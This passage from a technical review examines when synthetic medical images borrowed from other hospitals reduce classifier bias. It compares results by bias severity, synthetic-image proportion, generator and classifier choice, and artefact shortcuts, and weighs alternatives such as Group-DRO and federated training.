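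The study generated each synthetic scan from the participant's own scan, without borrowing from other people's. Overall accuracy improved, including on outside clinical scans, so a serious loss for the majority group is unlikely. However, estimating age is a different task from diagnosis, and standardising skin photographs could remove colour that a dermatologist needs.

### How far this supports borrowing between hospitals

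In Ktena and colleagues' skin and tissue experiments, the generator learned from images that the classifier's labelled set lacked, as a biased site's generator would if it could borrow images from other hospitals. In their X-ray experiment, synthetic images improved results at an outside hospital, and narrowed the gap between the sexes there, with no images from that hospital. Synthetic images can therefore help at other sites without borrowing, which makes the skin and tissue results harder to interpret. For example, we can't tell from the skin results how much the Australian and Colombian images added.

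The case for using other hospitals' data is stronger when it comes to training the generator. RoentGen-v2 failed most often for the group with the fewest real X-rays, and ordinary Stable Diffusion widened the gaps between groups on a small, unbalanced set of skin photographs. A generator that could learn from thousands of patients in an underrepresented group at another hospital should make better images of that group.

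The generators in these studies trained on real images pooled in one place. Hospitals that can't pool their images would have to link their generators, as FELICIA does, or train one generator across sites. Shaji and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained across sites made fewer atypical brain images. Ktena and colleagues suggest that hospitals might one day exchange private synthetic images, but they didn't test this, and they don't treat their own synthetic images as anonymous. The studies make it plausible that synthetic images of a missing patient group from other hospitals would help a biased site, provided that the generator is trained on enough of those patients and that a shortage of them caused the performance gap.

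## When does borrowing help more, and when less?

Synthetic images help a site most when its data are badly skewed but still include some real cases of the underrepresented group, and when the generator was trained on many such cases from other hospitals. They help little, or do harm, when they are of poor quality, when they greatly outnumber the real images in a small training set, or when the classifier can distinguish them from real ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied one of these conditions, not from hospitals that borrowed synthetic images from each other.

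### How severe the bias is

FELICIA's lead on the animal photographs was largest when the biased site's mix was most uneven. In a balanced collection, synthetic images may help every group. Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, used 656 skin photographs from Stanford, balanced by skin tone. Adding ten synthetic images for each real one raised accuracy at telling cancers from benign conditions by up to 6.9 points for the lightest skin and 7.5 for the darkest. These figures are rough because the test set had only 32 images per skin-tone group.

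Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tested much more severe bias, using photographs of birds and faces. In one task, the classifier separates water birds from land birds, but most water birds appear in front of water, so the background works as a shortcut. Each combination of bird and background is a group. One remedy, Group-DRO, needs no new images. It trains the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss L in whichever group g currently has the highest loss:

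$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The other remedy was to adapt Stable Diffusion to each group, pretrain the classifier on equal numbers of synthetic images per group, and then retrain only its last layer on the real images. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst-served group. In the severe version, 99.9% of the training images follow the shortcut.

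| Task | Bias | Ordinary training | Group-DRO | Synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | Original | 63.7 | 91.4 | 88.1 |
| Water or land bird | Severe | 29.0 | 23.5 | 84.2 |
| Blond hair or not | Original | 47.8 | 88.9 | 84.1 |
| Blond hair or not | Severe | 31.7 | 27.2 | 81.8 |
| Male or female face | Original | 74.3 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| Male or female face | Severe | 31.0 | 30.5 | 60.5 |

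Group-DRO performed best on all three tasks at the original level of bias, but its performance collapsed at the severe level. If the bird dataset kept its 4,795 training images, a 99.9% bias would leave about five that break the pattern. A network can memorise those five, however heavily they are weighted, without learning what such birds look like in general.

Synthetic pretraining still worked because Stable Diffusion had learned from images outside the collection. For example, to generate images of blond men for the severe version, Basu and colleagues used a model adapted to blond women and relied on what Stable Diffusion had already learned about men. This worked less well on the face task, where many of the generated images were irrelevant or looked unlike the collection. A hospital's own GAN would need a helping site to supply such outside information.

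FELICIA's benefit is limited because, without local examples, its generators made digits only at the border between the two clusters. The benefit should therefore grow as the underrepresented group gets rarer, then fall sharply as the number of local examples approaches zero. Nobody has measured where that drop occurs. Systems that send finished synthetic images from one hospital to another don't have this limit.

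### How many synthetic images

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Breast Cancer Detection Enhanced by Synthetic Ultrasound Image Augmentation*, added synthetic images to the training data of a classifier that several sites train together. Three public collections of breast ultrasound images, with 1,875, 647 and 163 images, stood in for hospitals. The researchers used FedAvg, a common form of federated learning that averages the sites' networks in proportion to their numbers of images, and FedProx, a variant that penalises each site's network for drifting away from the average.

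The researchers trained GANs to generate images of benign and malignant lesions and made 1,000 of each. Synthetic images made up about 12% of the training data. They repeated the experiment with a diffusion model. The table gives averages over the three sites.

| Measure | Training method | No synthetic images | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | FedAvg | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.936 |
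| AUC | FedProx | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Accuracy | FedAvg | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy | FedProx | 0.902 | 0.896 | 0.912 |

With FedAvg, adding another 2,000 GAN images lowered accuracy from 0.893 to 0.858, below the accuracy with none. AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.920, close to its starting value. Since the classifier still ranked the images almost as well as before, the extra images probably shifted its scores relative to the threshold, and resetting the threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy.

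The smallest site most resembles a hospital in need of help, but its results are obscured by the averages. With FedAvg, GAN images lowered its AUC from 0.938 to 0.917, although with FedProx they raised it slightly. Its reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 33 images, compared with 375 at the largest site, yet both sites count equally in the average. The whole two-point rise in average accuracy with FedAvg comes from two more images classified correctly at the smallest site. Pan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence.

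Their privacy claim depends on each hospital training its own generator and sharing only synthetic images, but in the experiment they trained the generators on the pooled real images of all three sites. A generator trained only on the smallest site's images would probably be much worse.

Too many synthetic images do harm because the generator's errors make up a growing part of the training data. Let P be the distribution of real images, G that of the generated ones, and M a mixture in which a share a is synthetic. The total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then

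$$d_{TV}(P, M) = a \cdot d_{TV}(P, G)$$

If the generator's distance from reality is 0.2, the mixture's distance is 0.024 when 12% of the images are synthetic and 0.16 when 80% are. The benefit of extra synthetic images levels off, so past some point they mostly add error.

Other studies found a similar pattern. In *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026), which covers several medical datasets, performance stayed close to the real-data baseline with a synthetic proportion of 22.7%, was fairly stable at 45.4% and typically fell at 90.9%. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), embryo-grading classifiers became significantly less accurate when more than 60% of the real images were replaced with synthetic ones. Replacing is harsher than adding because the classifier also loses real images.

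Adding more synthetic images often brings no further gain. Sagers and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond ten synthetic images per real one, though they tested up to 75. Kumarasinghe and colleagues increased their synthetic skin lesion images from 8,012 to 20,000, and the F2 score changed by less than 0.002. The best generators can support higher proportions of synthetic images. RoentGen-v2's X-rays outnumbered the real ones by more than eight to one and still helped at most of the outside hospitals.

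### Which generator, and which classifier

Diffusion images outperformed GAN images in every row of the breast ultrasound table. Some of the advantage may come from image size. The GAN's training was unstable above 128 × 128 pixels, so the researchers had to enlarge its images, while the diffusion model worked at 256 × 256.

The GAN in that test was a DCGAN. Khan (2026), in *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?*, tested the same type of GAN with 1,400 real scans per class. Adding 500 generated scans per class reduced errors in some classes and increased them in others, with no consistent gain. The generated scans had very poor FIDs, from 209 to 314. With only about 20 real images per class, as in Gupta and Brown's test, GAN images can do harm.

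A better GAN can help a little. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) trained twelve StyleGAN2-ADA models, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing angle, on a few hundred scans each. Of three classifiers, one did not benefit, and another's gains were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The third, MobileViTV2, became 1.02 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.54) when trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic scans.

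The choice of classifier can matter as much as the images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested two networks on the same seven lesion types, and the table gives the F2 score averaged over those types. The selected images come from their own method, which favours images that were useful for each lesion type in earlier tests.

| Training images | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.515 | 0.558 |
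| Real plus randomly drawn synthetic | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Real plus selected synthetic | 0.584 | 0.552 |

Synthetic images clearly helped Swin-B but did not help ResNet-50. Unselected synthetic images only brought Swin-B up to the level ResNet-50 reached on real images alone. The real-only scores come from single runs, but a hospital should still try a few classifiers on its real images before it looks for a partner hospital.

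### How much real data, and in what order

Sites with few real images have the most to gain, provided the generator was trained on more images than they have. In a test with nine skin diseases, Sagers and colleagues found that synthetic images raised accuracy by up to 13.2 points when the classifier had 32 real images per disease. With 228 per disease, the change ranged from −2.2 to +2.0 points and was never significant. The smallest of the three sites also gained the most in Chang and colleagues' brain scan test.

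A real image improved accuracy far more than a synthetic one. Adding 320 synthetic images per disease to 32 real ones worked about as well as adding 32 more real ones (29.4% and 26.3% accuracy, not a significant difference).

The order of training matters when real images are scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers on chest CT slices, adding 40,000 synthetic slices divided evenly among 20 combinations of sex, age band and diagnosis. They measured the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for each of the ten sex and age groups.

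| Real slices | Synthetic slices | Order | Average MCC | Worst group's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58,499 | None | – | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Class-balanced subset | None | – | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 40,000 | Mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | Mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 58,499 | 40,000 | Mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 585 | 40,000 | Synthetic first, then real | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

The two small-data classifiers used almost the same images, but the worst group's score was 0.37 higher for the one that trained on the synthetic slices first. The reason is probably the same as for RoentGen-v2's X-rays, and the imbalance was greater here, with 80 synthetic slices for every real one in the mixture.

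Ibrahim and colleagues used a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices as their baseline. A classifier trained on 500 real slices and 40,000 synthetic ones did worse, and they say the synthetic slices harmed it. They also say that mixing helped only above about 20,000 real slices. But none of their 22 training set-ups uses 500 real slices alone, so the result doesn't show that a hospital with only 500 would do better without the synthetic ones.

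The balance of the synthetic set also mattered. Pretraining on synthetic slices with the same patient mix as the real training set gave an average MCC about 0.12 lower than pretraining on a balanced set, and the MCC stayed below the real-only baseline however many real slices were used for later training. A biased site should therefore ask for equal numbers of images from each group rather than a copy of the helping site's mix.

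The generator was trained on 644 patients who were not in the classifier's training set, as it would be if another hospital had supplied it. The 585 slices were enough only because the generator had been trained on 62,829. But all the scans came from one collection, so the classifier did not have to cope with another hospital's patients.

The test may have the same flaw as the researchers' comparison of real and synthetic test sets. By their description of the data, they tested these classifiers on the same slices they had used to train the generator. This could inflate the score of every classifier that used synthetic slices, which affects the comparison with real-only training most. The comparison between mixing and pretraining is safer because both classifiers used the same synthetic slices.

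### Scanners and telltale artefacts

A classifier that can tell synthetic images from real ones may use the difference as a shortcut. In *Synthetic Simplicity* (2024), Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the standard two-chamber and four-chamber ultrasound views of the heart. When every two-chamber image in the training set was real and every four-chamber image was synthetic, accuracy on real four-chamber images fell to nearly zero because the network had learned to recognise the source of the image instead of the view. When each view was about half real and half synthetic, the problem disappeared.

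A hospital can easily create a milder version of this problem. Suppose it has 300 real photographs of cancers and 300 of benign lesions, few of which are moles, and adds 300 synthetic moles. Because every synthetic image is benign, a classifier can get all 300 right by spotting the generator's artefacts, without learning what a mole looks like. Its accuracy on real moles would then not improve. It may also learn that an image without artefacts is more likely to be cancer, since cancers make up half of those images but only a third of the whole set. Real patients' photographs never have these artefacts, so false alarms would rise.

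Borrowing is riskier if the clinic adds synthetic images only of diseased patients from the missing group. The GAN's artefacts would then be associated with disease, and the classifier could miss disease in real patients from that group, whose images lack them. The clinic can avoid this by using the same share of synthetic images for every diagnosis within every group, even where it has enough real ones.

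Artefacts in synthetic images can be invisible. In *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues split images into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Real and synthetic images differed at the high frequencies in all three of their collections, whether the generator was a GAN or a diffusion model.

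To correct this, they adjusted the high frequencies of each synthetic image to match the statistics of similar real images. This damaged the image, so they then passed it through a network trained only on real images to restore the detail. The table gives AUC for DenseNet, one of their three classifiers.

| Task | Generator | Real images only | Plus synthetic | Plus corrected synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
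| Enlarged heart, X-ray | GAN | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.899 |
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photograph | Diffusion | 0.840 | 0.863 | 0.879 |
| Brain tumour, MRI | GAN | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.855 |

Uncorrected images lowered AUC on the brain scans, and the correction turned the loss into a small gain. The two other classifiers also did better with corrected images than with uncorrected ones on all three tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend passing real images through the same process, in training and in use, but they did not include a classifier trained only on processed real images in their comparison, so some of the gain could come from the processing itself.

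Because the correction learns only from real images, a biased site could in principle use it to make another hospital's synthetic images look more like those from its own scanner, though nobody appears to have tested this. The correction may work less well for skin photographs, because the retinal photographs, the only colour images in the study, still differed somewhat from real ones after correction.

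Preparing all the images the same way removes the simplest clues to their source. Noriega Cedeño put real and synthetic brain scans through identical steps and blanked the background before resizing. Resizing first would have blurred the background into the edge of the brain, leaving a mark that revealed the source.

### When a simpler method is enough

If a site has some real images of the missing group, it can oversample them or weight errors on them more heavily. Lin and colleagues instead changed the training loss so that it directly penalises ranking a diseased patient below a healthy one, with a focus on the group that fares worst. Across four diseases and 17 ways of grouping patients, the gap between groups shrank in 15 cases, and by more than 35% in 12 of them. AUC usually changed by about 1% or less. The method did better than oversampling overall, but the gap between racial groups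 on one X-ray task grew by 32%, so it isn't safe to apply without checking.

Group-DRO's results on the bird photographs suggest that such methods need few images. It reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst-served group, although the smallest group had only 56 images. The network had already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and a disease may be harder to learn than a bird's background. Even so, a hospital with fifty or more real images of the missing group should try reweighting before borrowing, though reweighting will probably fail with only five.

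If other hospitals have the missing cases and the rules allow them to share model updates, they can train the classifier itself together. The classifier then learns from real images of the missing group. In FedProx, site k trains its copy w to minimise

$$f_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

where f_k is the loss on the site's own images, w^t is the current average and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the breast ultrasound test, switching from FedAvg to FedProx raised the average AUC from 0.921 to 0.943. Adding GAN images to FedAvg raised it only to 0.924, and diffusion images to 0.936. FedProx without any synthetic images even slightly beat a classifier trained on the pooled real images (0.939). Pooling normally sets the upper limit, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

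Federated training doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, though. The server weights each site by its number of images, so the largest of the three ultrasound collections got about 70% of the weight and the smallest 6%. A group that is also rare at the largest hospitals would have little influence on the shared classifier, just as it would on Chang and colleagues' generator, unless the sites gave that group's images more weight.

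Synthetic images have two advantages over a federated classifier. A hospital can reuse them for other tasks, while a federated classifier performs only the task the hospitals agreed on. Hospitals can also use them under sharing rules as strict as those Rajotte and colleagues assumed, which rule out federated training. A site that needs neither advantage should start with federated training, and can add synthetic images later if tests on real patients from the missing group show a further gain.
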